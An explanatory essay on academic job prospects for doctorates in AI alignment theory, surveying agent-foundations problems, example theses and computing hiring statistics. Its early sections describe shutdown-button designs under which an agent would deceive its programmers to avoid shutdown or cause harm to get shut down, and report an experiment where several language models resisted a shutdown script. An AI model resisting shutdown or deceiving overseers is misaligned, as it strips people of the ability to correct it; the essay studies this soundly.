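# Academic job prospects for doctorates in alignment theory

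## Alignment theory as a doctoral subject

Alignment theory is the mathematical and conceptual study of how to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Its researchers work mostly with definitions, models and proofs, and rarely run experiments on trained systems. The subject does not yet have its own departments, so students take their doctorates in computer science, statistics, philosophy or another established field. Those who want to stay in a university then compete for jobs in that field against people whose topics its professors already know. It is uncertain how alignment theory graduates fare, partly because no census of them seems to exist.

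One part of the subject, agent foundations, is the study of what a rational agent is and how an agent should reason about a world it is part of. Two of its problems, embedded agency and corrigibility, are fairly typical of what a doctoral student would spend several years on.

### An agent that can read its own source code

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they act on, such as robots and people. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) begins with a man playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Standard theories of rational choice describe agents like him. Robots and people, by contrast, have no clean boundary with their surroundings, are too small to hold a full model of them, can reason about and alter themselves, and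 are made of the same stuff as everything else.

The trouble starts with a simple choice. A computer program can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and only the money counts. The program has its own source code and the source code of its world, which pays out whatever the program takes. For a limited time, it searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the five I get this much, and if I take the ten I get that much". If it finds one in which the five pays more, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, it always finds such a proof and takes the five, though one would expect the search to fail.

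This happens because of how formal logic treats the word "if". Suppose there is a proof of the statement "if the program takes the five it gets five dollars, and if it takes the ten it gets nothing". The program finds the proof and takes the five, which makes the first half of the statement true. The second half is also true, because the program does not take the ten, and in formal logic a conditional with a false "if" clause counts as true whatever follows. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true, and the program can prove this from its own code. Under Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove that a proof of some statement would make that statement true can also prove the statement itself. The proof therefore exists, and the program finds it and passes up the ten dollars. More thinking does not help, because the program's own reasoning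 leads it to this choice.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged the example slightly by making the ten a default. But ordinary probability theory has a related problem. If an agent is certain it will take the five, it assigns a probability of zero to taking the ten, and the usual formula for the expected value of taking the ten then divides zero by zero. People still manage to take the ten, and Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of how an agent that knows its own workings could do so reliably. A later paper, *Embedded universal predictive intelligence*, extends AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner that stands outside its environment, to agents that must predict their own actions.

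### The shutdown button

Corrigibility is on Demski and Garrabrant's list of open problems, but the idea is older. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the word for a system that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. The system lets them alter it or switch it off and does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs its safety devices, or at least reports when they break, and it builds other systems only if those are corrigible too.

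"Corrigibility" reduces the problem of correcting an AI agent to a shutdown button, which is simple enough to analyze mathematically. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written down a working goal, which may contain mistakes, and a second goal that rewards shutting down. The obvious design scores the agent on the working goal if nobody presses the button and on the shutdown goal if somebody does. The agent's behavior then depends on the size of the shutdown reward. If the reward is too small, the agent does better with the button unpressed and will sacrifice some of its working goal to prevent a press, for instance by deceiving the programmers. If it is too large, the agent does better with the button pressed and may do harm on purpose so that someone presses it.

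Soares and colleagues next tried to make the two cases equal in value. When someone presses the button, the agent receives a correction, which is a bonus equal to what it would have expected to earn with the button unpressed minus what it expects to earn from the shutdown goal. This fixes the faults of the first design, and the agent does shut down on command. But if the agent is writing the control software for heavy machinery on a building site, it will not go to even slight trouble to make those machines obey a stop command, because the correction makes up for whatever it would lose in a shutdown.

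Another, odder failure is that the agent may arrange its own shutdown to avoid a bad result. Suppose it gets ten points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects five points. If it builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The correction for a press therefore rises to ten, and the agent expects ten points either way.

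Soares and colleagues concluded that no solution to the shutdown problem yet existed. *The Off-Switch Game* later recast the problem as a game between a human and a machine. Philosophers still argue over how hard it is. Thorstad (2026) contends in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the published arguments for its difficulty support fears of catastrophe only with substantial further assumptions, and that the technical remedies considerably reduce performance.

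### Theorems and experiments

Thorstad examines theorems and experiments on shutdown, which makes the boundary between alignment theory and empirical AI safety easy to see. He sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Given six assumptions about an agent's preferences and planning, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button is not pressed will reliably act to prevent the press. A reader can check the proof without a computer, and a critic who rejects the conclusion disputes the assumptions.

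He also describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that the next request for a problem would run a shutdown script. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Telling the models to comply cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that a clearer instruction eliminated the behaviour in the three models they tried. Experimental results like these go out of date as models change, while a theorem stays true but may not describe any system that people build.

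Empirical AI safety is experimental work on trained models, including interpretability (working out what goes on inside a network), robustness and evaluation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) puts theory under a separate heading, which includes embedded agents, causal models of incentives and formal accounts of power-seeking.

Counts of AI-safety posts don't show how many jobs exist for alignment theorists, because the label "AI safety" covers both theoretical and empirical work. A department that hires someone to test language models adds one to the count without creating an opening for someone who proves theorems about shutdown, and it may have filled the only AI-safety post it will have for years. The count also misses theorists whom universities hire as statisticians or decision theorists.

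### What the theses contain

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), an Oxford doctoral thesis in statistics built around three research papers, comes close to pure theory. Carey's main tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what affects what, and in which some points stand for an agent's decisions and others for its payoffs. He uses the shape of the graph to work out when an agent could have an incentive to respond to an instruction or to control some part of its surroundings. A chapter on shutdown contains a proof that an AI system will not harm its human overseer if the system is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. Carey calls his approach "conceptual and theoretical" and includes no experiments on AI systems.

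A philosophy thesis can be just as theoretical but look quite different. In *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (2023), a philosophy thesis at the University of California, Irvine, in the field of logic and philosophy of science, Herrmann asks how an agent who sees herself as part of nature can also see herself as making choices. His answer, roughly, is that she considers something under her control when the outcomes she prefers are also the ones she thinks more probable. He states that an embedded agent, in Demski and Garrabrant's sense, is a naturalised agent in his, but his section on embedded agency fills about two of some 120 pages. A philosopher leafing through the thesis would correctly take it for one on decision theory, and a search for alignment theses by title would miss it. By contrast, Everitt's thesis at the Australian National University, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*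 (2019), names the subject in its title.

Computer scientists can combine proofs with experiments in one thesis. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) first proposes a way to limit an agent's side effects and tests it in small grid worlds and in environments based on Conway's Game of Life. He then proves that, in a range of situations, most goals one could give an agent have an optimal strategy that avoids deactivation. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes what this implies, arguing that "power" in Turner's sense means only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, so an agent may seek it without disempowering anybody.

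Turner took his degree at Oregon State University. At Berkeley, Dennis (2023), in *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims*, developed a theory of statements about the agent that receives them, such as "you are unlikely to be able to fix the engine". He ended with a training method that he tested on mazes and a simulated hopping robot. There are so few theses that classifying Turner and Dennis as theorists or as experimenters makes a difference to the count. The subject would also suit mathematics departments, since much of the puzzle about the two banknotes is mathematical logic, but Carey, Herrmann, Turner and Dennis all graduated in other fields.

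### The academic ladder

After the doctorate, the usual next step is a postdoc, a fixed-term research job of one to three years. The path then varies by country. In the United States and Canada, the main entry point is an assistant professorship on the "tenure track". After about six years, the university reviews the assistant professor's work and either makes the appointment permanent, normally with promotion to associate professor, or ends it. Huttegger, who chaired Herrmann's committee at Irvine, began a postdoc in Austria in 2006 and became an assistant professor at Irvine in 2008, an associate professor in 2010 and a full professor in 2015, according to his curriculum vitae (Huttegger 2024). His promotion after two years as an assistant professor was unusually quick.

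In Britain the equivalent post is a permanent lectureship, which some universities now call an assistant or associate professorship. The contract is open-ended from the start, subject to probation, and the lecturer may later become a senior lecturer or reader and then a professor. Some lectureships are fixed-term, so the title alone does not show whether a post is permanent.

Academic career systems differ across continental Europe. In Germany, researchers often work on fixed-term contracts for many years, and for many the first permanent post is a full professorship. They qualify for it through a junior professorship or the habilitation, traditionally a second large thesis. France offers a permanent junior post, *maître de conférences*, much earlier. People also move between systems. Hartmann (2023), a philosopher of science, lists a readership, a professorship at the London School of Economics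 from 2006 and a chair at Tilburg in the Netherlands from 2007.

For a student asking about her prospects, an American assistant professorship and a permanent British lectureship are the same kind of success, although the assistant professorship is not permanent. A postdoc is not that kind of success, so counting all three together makes the field's job prospects look better than they are.

### A question that evidence could answer

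Many people with theses on mainstream topics never become professors, so finding that many people with alignment theses don't either would be weak evidence that the topic hurt their chances. A more useful comparison is with candidates who chose a mainstream topic but came from similar departments in about the same year, with comparable publications and referees. This would help show whether the niche topic lowers the chance of an academic post and, if so, how.

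Suitable theses for such a comparison are not hard to find on paper. *Causality and strategic reasoning*, another Oxford thesis, also combines causal models with the study of decisions, but its abstract presents the result as a contribution to AI in general. Herrmann could be paired with Campbell-Moore (2016), whose *Self-referential probability* is a Munich philosophy thesis on beliefs that refer to their own probability. Turner could be paired with Morrill (2022), whose *Hindsight Rational Learning for Sequential Decision-Making* is an Alberta computing thesis on machines that learn from regret, meaning how much better they could have done. Some theses would fit on either side of the comparison, such as Hyland's (2026) *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, which studies how to harness self-interest among human and artificial agents. A few pairs are better suited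 to showing how a topic helps or hurts than to estimating a rate, since luck in a single hiring season could outweigh any effect of the topic.

The topic could hurt a candidate's chances if few advertisements ask for such work, or if hiring committees rate it lower or cannot tell which field it belongs to. Or the candidate may never apply to universities because a laboratory or a research charity makes an offer first, in which case her absence from the faculty lists would not show how universities judge the topic. The acknowledgements give some reason to take this last possibility seriously. Carey thanks Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, for funding his studies, and Turner and Herrmann both thank the Long-Term Future Fund, which also makes grants for AI-safety work. All three had backers outside the university before they graduated, and probably knew of jobs outside it too.

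## How many academic posts there are and how many doctorates compete for them

New computer science PhDs have poor odds of getting a tenure-track post, whatever their thesis topic. Universities now advertise roughly three such posts for every ten new North American PhDs in the field, down from about five two years earlier. Many of those posts go to people who are already professors elsewhere.

These estimates are possible because the records for computing are unusually good. Computing departments answer a yearly survey, and Craig Wills, a computer scientist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, has spent a decade counting their job advertisements.

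### A record number of doctorates

The *Taulbee Survey 2025*, from the Computing Research Association (CRA), covers departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates in computing. Its degree counts are for the academic year 2024–25.

CRA's *Doctoral Programs*, the survey's chapter on doctorates, tracks trends using a fixed group of 63 departments that supplied full data every year from 2020. These departments awarded 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, 16.1 per cent more than the year before and 50.6 per cent more than in 2020. All the departments that answered the survey awarded 1,909 in total, which is the better number for counting competitors.

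The increase comes from the large classes that departments admitted between 2020 and 2022. The fixed group took in 1,714 new doctoral students in 2021 but only 1,446 in 2025, so CRA thinks the number of doctorates may be at or near its peak. But CRA doesn't expect the smaller intakes to reduce the number of graduates until the early 2030s, which is too late to help people applying soon.

Most of these people leave universities. American departments reported 2,093 new doctorates in computing, including computer engineering and information science, and knew the jobs of 1,515 of them. Of those, CRA found 61.7 per cent in industry and 32.2 per cent, or 488 people, in academia. Eleven were unemployed. The departments did not know what the other 578 were doing, so the academic share of all 2,093 could be anywhere from 23 per cent, if none of the 578 went into academia, to 51 per cent, if all of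 them did. The share also varies from year to year. In the fixed group it fell from 40.1 per cent in 2024 to 33.1 per cent in 2025.

"Academia" here covers much more than the tenure track, and CRA does not break the category down. *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, another chapter of CRA's survey, gives a partial idea of the mix. Departments reported hiring 113 people straight from the doctorate, of whom 57 became postdocs, about 37 assistant professors and 14 teaching professors, who are mostly outside the tenure track. If the 488 doctorates who went into academia were hired in the same proportions, about a third went directly into tenure-track posts, or roughly one in ten of all doctorates with known jobs. This is only a rough estimate, because the sample is small and leaves out colleges that award no doctorates.

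### Counting the advertisements

Wills (2023), in *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches*, counted tenured and tenure-track posts starting in 2024. He searched four job sites and a mailing list for advertisements that appeared between August and mid-November 2023. He left out teaching posts, research posts, and jobs for computer scientists in other departments, such as engineering or business. He found 423 institutions, 396 of them American, advertising 865 posts according to his summary and 879 according to his tables.

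About a third of that total, roughly 290 of the 879 posts, is an assumption. One institution in five gave no number and wrote "multiple positions" or something similar. Wills counted each of these advertisements as three posts, or as four if the department was among the top 100 in a well-known American ranking. He based these numbers on earlier surveys, in which departments that advertised this way said they typically wanted three or four people. But a department that advertises in October can change its hiring plans by March.

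The count also includes about 341 posts at institutions whose highest computing degree is a bachelor's or a master's. These are tenure-track posts like the others, but a doctoral student at a research university may not have them in mind. A student who would be happy at a small college has a noticeably larger market than one who would not.

The number of posts has dropped sharply. Wills (2022) counted close to 1,000 for 2023, at 437 institutions. The only figure for 2026 is second-hand. *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education*, an article on the recruitment site Academic Jobs, reports 588 posts at 311 institutions, a third fewer than in 2024. The article does not name its source, but the figures look like a later edition of Wills's count, since the categories match his and 588 is 33 per cent below his 879 for 2024. The 2026 figure is probably right, though it deserves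 less trust than the 2024 one.

Academic Jobs' companion article, *Computer Science Jobs in Academia*, says that each American post attracts more than 600 applications, again without giving a source. The same article advises each candidate to apply for 50 to 100 posts, so even if the figure is right, a candidate's chance of getting a job is better than one in 600.

### Freezes and shrinking departments

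Universities freeze some posts after advertising them. In March 2025, after the new American administration had disrupted federal research funding, CRA asked computing departments about their searches. CRA's *Computing Research News* (2025) reported answers from 134 academic leaders at 126 institutions. Of those who had launched a search, 23 per cent reported a full or partial hiring freeze. The pauses affected about 50 tenure-track posts, or 15 per cent of those open, and about 20 teaching posts. One respondent reported informal signals from campus leadership but no formal freeze yet.

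CRA warned that the damage was probably greater than this, since more universities announced freezes after the survey closed. Its later data, from the Taulbee survey, are less alarming. Of the 98 reasons departments gave for posts going unfilled in 2025, only 7 were that the post was on hold for administrative reasons. Some paused searches may have gone ahead after all, or departments may not have counted searches cancelled by the university as ones they had tried to complete.

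Computing departments shrank in 2025. In a fixed group of 89 departments, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6 per cent to 1,100. The numbers of associate and full professors also fell, by 1.1 and 5.4 per cent, which suggests that promotions alone don't explain the drop in assistant professors. It was the first time since 2020 that all three ranks had shrunk in the same year. Across all fields, however, the number of tenure-track faculty rose by 7 per cent in 2025, according to a survey by an association of university personnel officers described in Higher Ed Dive's *Colleges made deep staff cuts while adding tenure-track faculty last year*.

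The departments that responded to CRA nevertheless expected their number of assistant professors to grow by 11.5 per cent within a year, from 1,475 to 1,645. They would have to hire more than 170 people to reach that number, because some current assistant professors will win tenure or leave.

They may not manage it. They tried to hire 388 assistant professors in 2025 and got 303. They also made these plans before the latest drop in student numbers, and universities find it hard to justify new professors when there are fewer students to teach. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Rembert, 2026) gives preliminary figures for the autumn of 2026. Undergraduate enrolment in computing fell by more than 12 per cent in one year and by 18.4 per cent over two years. Graduate enrolment fell by more than 10 per cent in one year and by 27.1 per cent over two years.

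### Posts divided by doctorates

The simplest measure of the competition is the ratio of advertised posts to new doctorates. With 588 posts and 1,909 doctorates, that is about 31 posts for every 100 graduates.

The figure of 1,909 doctorates is for 2025, so the 2024 total has to be estimated. The fixed group of 63 departments awarded 1,164 doctorates in 2024 and 1,351 in 2025. If the other departments grew at the same rate, all departments together awarded about 1,645 in 2024. Dividing Wills's 879 posts by 1,645 gives 0.53 posts per doctorate. The ratio therefore fell by about two-fifths in two years, more because there were fewer posts than because there were more doctorates.

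Both counts in the ratio are incomplete, because some universities that award doctorates did not answer the survey and some departments advertise after mid-November. CRA's own hiring figures include posts advertised later and don't rely on a recruitment site, but they cover only departments that award doctorates. They also show both how many posts departments wanted to fill and how many newcomers got.

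| What is counted | Posts | Per 100 new computer science doctorates |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised tenure-track posts for 2026 (Academic Jobs, second-hand) | 588 | 31 |
| Assistant professorships that doctoral departments tried to fill, 2025 (CRA) | 388 | 20 |
| Assistant professorships they filled | 303 | 16 |
| Of these, posts that went to new doctorates or recent postdocs (estimate) | about 165 | 9 |

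The last row is an estimate because departments reported the previous position of only 218 of the 303 new assistant professors. Of those 218, 38 per cent had been postdocs and 17 per cent had come straight from the doctorate. Applying the combined 55 per cent to all 303 gives about 165.

A different calculation gives a similar answer. In the median department of CRA's fixed group, each tenure-track professor accounts for about 0.45 doctorates a year. At that rate, a professor who stays for 30 years trains 13 or 14 doctoral students. If the department does not grow, only one of them, or about 7 per cent, can take over the post. The rest must go to growing departments, to colleges without doctoral students, abroad or out of academia. This happens because professors train many more people than are needed to replace them, and it has little to do with hiring freezes or any particular year.

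### Who else is in the queue

None of these ratios is the probability that a particular graduate gets a job, partly because new graduates compete with people who finished earlier. More than twice as many of the new assistant professors came from postdocs as straight from the doctorate, so someone who applies only in her final year probably has a lower chance than the ratio. If the numbers of posts and doctorates stayed the same each year, her chance of eventually getting a post would still equal the yearly ratio, because the older candidates ahead of her would be balanced by the younger ones she competes against later. But the number of posts fell, and people who missed out then may well try again, competing with the largest graduating classes on record.

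New doctorates also compete with established professors. CRA found that 34 per cent of new assistant professors came from another university. Each move leaves a vacancy at the old department. If that department advertises it, the two advertisements together produce one opening for a newcomer. If a hiring freeze prevents it from advertising, newcomers lose a place.

Foreign applicants are harder to count. Someone with a doctorate from Oxford or Munich can apply for an American post but does not appear among the 1,909. Of 246 new assistant professors, 64 were non-residents, but many of them may have trained in the United States, since about half of the computer science doctorates in the survey also went to non-residents. Few people with American doctorates go abroad. Of the 1,472 whose location CRA knew, 1,368 stayed and only 20 went to the European Union.

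Departments left 85 of their 388 assistant professorships empty, but these posts usually did not become openings for people still without a job. Of the 98 explanations for failed searches across all types of post, 45 were that candidates had turned the department down, and only 21 were that it had found nobody suitable. Several departments may pursue the same few people, and those that lose may hire nobody that year. Some leaders told CRA in March 2025 that if their first offers failed, they might not be able to make offers to anyone else.

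The largest correction raises the candidate's chances, because most computing graduates go into industry and many of them never wanted to be professors. If only the 488 who entered academia were competing, the 165 or so posts for newcomers would be enough for one in three. Assuming that the graduates with unknown jobs split in the same way as the rest, it would be one in four. Counting people who applied for professorships, failed and joined a company as industry makes these estimates too high, while leaving out tenure-track posts at colleges without doctoral programmes makes them too low. A fair guess is that a computing graduate who wants a tenure-track post, and is willing to do a postdoc first, has a chance closer to one in four than to one in ten.

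That guess does not carry over to other countries or disciplines. Wills counted 74 posts at 27 institutions outside the United States, but he included only institutions that advertised on the sites he searched, so his count is of little use to someone looking for a British lectureship. A philosopher such as Herrmann or a statistician such as Carey cannot estimate their odds from the computing figures either, because mathematics and philosophy departments hire in separate markets. In philosophy at least, far fewer people leave because a company has offered them research work in their subject. When a larger share of graduates compete for academic posts, each has worse odds for the same number of posts per doctorate.

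### Posts for theorists

An alignment theorist has no realistic chance at most of the posts. Wills sorted the topics in the advertisements into 16 areas. If an advertisement for one post named four topics, he counted a quarter of a post for each. Artificial intelligence, machine learning and data mining together made up 21 per cent of the posts for 2024, the highest share in ten years. Security made up 18 per cent, data science 10 per cent, and systems and networking 9 per cent.

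Theory and algorithms ranked below these four, so their share was 9 per cent at most. The percentages apply only to the 640 posts for which departments named a topic, which makes about 135 posts in artificial intelligence and about 60 at most in theory. Not all of those 60 would suit an alignment theorist, because "theory" includes quantum computing, formal methods and software verification. Demand for theory was concentrated in universities that award doctorates, where it was the third most sought-after area, and was far lower at colleges that teach only bachelor's or master's students.

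Someone with a thesis like Turner's could also apply for posts in artificial intelligence. Wills's list of topics for that area includes reinforcement learning and "responsible AI", but not alignment or AI safety. Departments named no topic for 239 posts, more than a quarter of the total, so applicants from any area could apply for them. Bachelor's colleges had the highest share of such posts, at 42 per cent.

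The number of posts in artificial intelligence probably fell slightly between 2024 and 2026, from about 185 (21 per cent of 879) to about 171 (29 per cent of 588), assuming departments named topics about as often in both years. Academic Jobs, which gives the 29 per cent figure, describes these posts as having bucked the downward trend, but their share rose because other areas lost more. Academic Jobs also claims that jobs in pure theory are becoming scarcer, but gives no figure. If theory kept its share of the smaller total, there were at most about 40 such posts in 2026.

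Artificial intelligence accounts for a large share of the advertisements, but jobs in it are still not easy to get. CRA reports that it is also the most common specialty among new computing doctorates. An alignment theorist who applies for these posts therefore competes with the largest group of graduates in the field, most of whom have work that the department will immediately recognise as artificial intelligence.

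## How a hiring committee reads a thesis on alignment theory

A tenure-track hiring committee usually consists of a few professors from the department, and often none of them works on the candidate's subject. They may have hundreds of applications and reject most of them quickly. They then read the papers and reference letters of the remaining candidates and invite a handful to give a talk and meet the department. The professors vote, and a dean approves the offer. British universities follow roughly the same order but fit the talk and a panel interview into a day or two.

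Alignment theorists have a disadvantage at several of these stages, mostly because the committee has to work out what their subject is before it can judge whether they are good at it.

### The advertisement and the first sift

A philosophy department advertises an area of specialisation (AOS), the subfield in which it wants research, and often adds areas in which it needs teaching. Herrmann could truthfully answer an advertisement for decision theory or philosophy of science, but he might never see one for embedded agency. Computing departments tend to name whole areas, such as artificial intelligence or theory, or no area at all. Mathematics departments often look for someone who fits an existing research group. For an alignment theorist, that group would be in logic, or perhaps probability, and many American mathematics departments have few or no logicians.

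In the first round of screening, a reader may spend only a few minutes on each file. That is enough time to check where the candidate studied, who supervised the thesis and where the papers appeared, and to read the first page of the research statement, but not to learn a new subject.

The best available measure of how many readers would already know the subject is a small survey. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He got 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academic researchers. One of the terms he asked about was "instrumental convergence", the subject of Turner's theorems. It is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard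 of the term or had only heard of it, compared with 70 per cent of academics. Another 21 per cent of all respondents knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract says that 21 per cent had "heard of" the term, but his results imply that at least 37 per cent had.

These figures are only a rough guide to what hiring committees know. Field sent about 100 of his invitations to doctoral students, who rarely vote on hiring. People interested in AI safety may also have been more likely to reply. If so, the typical professor knew even less than the figures suggest. The terms may have become better known since the survey came out in February 2025. Field did not ask about corrigibility or embedded agency.

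A candidate can succeed with a topic the committee doesn't know. In the same survey, 44 per cent of academics had at most heard of Markov random fields, a textbook topic in machine learning. A professor who knows nothing about them can still see that a candidate has published on them at a selective conference, and can trust that the referees understood the paper. Professors often lack that assurance with alignment theory.

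Open hostility doesn't seem to be the main problem either. Field found that 77 per cent of respondents thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But 43 per cent thought people overstate the catastrophic risks. A candidate who opens her research statement with human extinction may therefore lose readers who would have been interested in her theorems.

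### Where the founding papers appeared

Computing departments give most credit for papers at selective conferences, while mathematics and philosophy departments count journal articles. The three best-known papers in agent foundations would earn little credit by either standard.

Soares and colleagues presented "Corrigibility" at a workshop on AI and ethics at the January 2015 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit where three of the four authors worked, announced the paper's acceptance in *New paper* (2014). Conference workshops are mainly for early work, and a computing committee normally gives them little credit, however prestigious the main conference is. Demski and Garrabrant published "Embedded Agency" as a series of posts on a web forum and then as a preprint, so it would not count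 as a refereed paper.

The third paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), had a more conventional start. It is about how to be uncertain of a mathematical statement. For example, someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi should presumably give a probability of about 10 per cent to its being a 7. But in probability theory, if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. In formal logic, every statement implies any true statement, so if the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. A perfect reasoner must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating it.

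The proposed solution is to treat beliefs as prices on a stock market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 50 per cent. The prices change from day to day as a theorem prover works through more statements. The prices count as reasonable if no trader using a fairly fast algorithm can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The main theorem is that a computer program can set prices that meet this condition.

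Much else follows from it. For instance, if the price of a statement kept rising and falling forever, a trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly buying low and selling high, so the price must settle down.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) is the short version of a long preprint, presented at TARK, a small refereed conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge. It leaves out the proofs for lack of space and refers readers to the preprint, so a mathematician on a hiring committee would have to look for them there. Mathematicians are used to preprints because their journals are slow, but they expect a good result to reach a journal eventually. A philosopher would find the paper more familiar, because it traces the problem to I. J. Good and Ian Hacking, and its condition on prices is a weaker form of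 the "Dutch book" argument, which philosophers have long used to show that a person with inconsistent beliefs can be made to lose money.

The founding papers of alignment theory affect a candidate's application because she builds on them, and a sceptical professor may look them up. The referees of her own papers may never have come across the problem, which makes rejection more likely. She can publish in better-known places than the founders did, usually by recasting the problem in terms the referees know. If she doesn't publish there, the committee has to read her work to judge it, and few committees have time to do that for every file.

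### Letters, talk, teaching and money

Most candidates need at least three reference letters. The most useful come from professors the committee knows who can compare the candidate with others in the same field. Many of the people who could best judge a thesis on agent foundations have worked outside universities. The short paper on logical induction has five authors, all of whom gave MIRI as their address. A letter from one of them might be the best informed in the file, but a committee would have trouble weighing it, because the writer has probably not supervised many students who became professors. Herrmann was better placed, because his committee chair, Huttegger, could tell philosophers how Herrmann compared with other decision theorists. Letters probably matter most in mathematics, where few people outside a specialism can follow the papers.

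The job talk lasts about an hour, and most of the audience works in other areas. Alignment theory suits such an audience because many of its problems are easy to state. Anyone can follow the example of a program that takes five dollars instead of ten, or of an agent that builds an arm to press its own shutdown button.

The questions afterwards are harder. Computer scientists will want to know whether any real system behaves like this, and whether the proposed remedy works on one. A candidate like Carey, who ran no experiments, has to persuade them that the theorem is still valuable. Mathematicians are more likely to ask whether the theorem is deep. Much of the work in alignment theory can go into finding the right definition. The proof may then be short, and a mathematician may mistake a short proof for a minor result. Philosophers are comfortable with definitions and unsolved problems, but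 they will challenge the assumptions and ask what follows for rational choice in general.

Teaching matters most at colleges without doctoral students, but research universities also need people to cover their courses. An alignment theorist from a computing department can normally teach algorithms, probability and machine learning, so she is no worse off than other theorists. In philosophy the topic may help, because a decision theorist who can also teach the ethics of AI meets two teaching needs. Mathematics departments need people to teach calculus and linear algebra to large classes, and someone with a doctorate in computing may never have done that.

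A candidate's prospects of winning grants matter most in computing, where professors typically pay their doctoral students out of grants. Alignment theorists need little equipment, and some already have private funding. A department may still give this money less weight, because foundations often pay the university less for overheads than government agencies do, and the few donors may not stay interested for the length of a career. Government agencies usually ask specialists from established fields to assess proposals, so a grant application on corrigibility meets the same unfamiliarity as a job application.

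### Theses that cross disciplines

No study seems to have followed alignment theorists through the job market. The closest evidence comes from studies of interdisciplinary theses, which are also hard for a committee to judge. These studies at first appear to disagree.

In *Interdisciplinary research and the early career*, Millar (2013) used a 2008 national survey to study people who earned American science doctorates between 2004 and 2007. Those with interdisciplinary dissertations were more likely to get a position in academia. Among those working in universities, an interdisciplinary dissertation had no dramatic effect on the type of post, although the effect differed between the study's two cohorts.

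Kniffin and Hanks (2017), in *Antecedents and near-term consequences for interdisciplinary dissertators*, found less encouraging results in a survey of everyone who earned a research doctorate in the United States in the year to June 2010, about 93 per cent of whom answered. They counted a dissertation as interdisciplinary if its author named a second field for it, as about 30 per cent of American citizens did. After allowing for field, background and type of university, 41.7 per cent of the interdisciplinary graduates took a postdoc, compared with 37.0 per cent of the others. The interdisciplinary graduates also earned about 2 per cent less in their first year because more of them took postdocs.

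*A Multilevel Analysis to Examine Interdisciplinary Research Experience Among Doctoral Graduates* (2024) used the 2021 edition of the same survey, with 28,928 graduates. Writing an interdisciplinary dissertation made no statistically significant difference to a graduate's chance of a faculty job. Graduates of universities where such dissertations were common had a lower chance, whether or not their own dissertations were interdisciplinary, and the prestige of the university also mattered.

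These studies counted different kinds of jobs, which could explain most of the disagreement. If Millar's academic positions include postdocs, the extra postdocs that Kniffin and Hanks found could produce Millar's result even if no more graduates became professors. An interdisciplinary thesis may keep people in universities longer without making them more likely to get a permanent post.

The most prestigious universities seem less keen on interdisciplinary theses, such as those on alignment theory. Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, studied 32,977 people who earned doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and then won tenure-track posts at 355 American universities. They scored each person's doctoral research from 0 to 1 for how widely it ranged across fields, and the average was about 0.45. In four of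 the five broad areas, the odds of a post at a university in the top 5 per cent were between 10.5 and 13.1 per cent lower for each extra 0.1 on this score. The effect is modest, since someone with a 10 per cent chance would drop to about 9 per cent.

Mathematics and computing was the only area where Zheng and colleagues did not find this overall pattern. Even there, a wide-ranging thesis counted against people from the most prestigious universities who were seeking posts at similar places. None of the five areas was the humanities, so the study offers little guidance to philosophers. Since everyone in it had won a tenure-track post, it cannot show whether a wide-ranging thesis prevents people from getting one.

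It is also unclear whether an alignment thesis is interdisciplinary by these studies' definitions. Turner could have answered the graduate survey truthfully without naming a second field, and someone who cites only machine learning and logic might get a low interdisciplinarity score from Zheng and colleagues. Her thesis is unusual because few people in her own field work on the problem, so the studies' percentages don't apply to her.

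Zheng and colleagues compared new professors' doctoral papers with the work of people already in their departments. The work of those with narrower theses was closer to that of their new colleagues, especially at high-ranking universities. This fits an argument by the sociologist Andrew Abbott, which Kniffin and Hanks cite, that disciplines reproduce themselves because departments do the hiring. The same may apply to alignment theorists. Few departments already have one, so a new one has few colleagues whose work resembles hers, even if every paper she cites comes from computer science.

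Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which interdisciplinary work took longer to attract citations, and people who did a lot of it early in their careers won fewer grants, though some may overtake specialists later. A hiring committee sees only the first few years. If work on a little-known problem is as slow to attract citations, an alignment theorist will be applying for jobs before many people have cited her.

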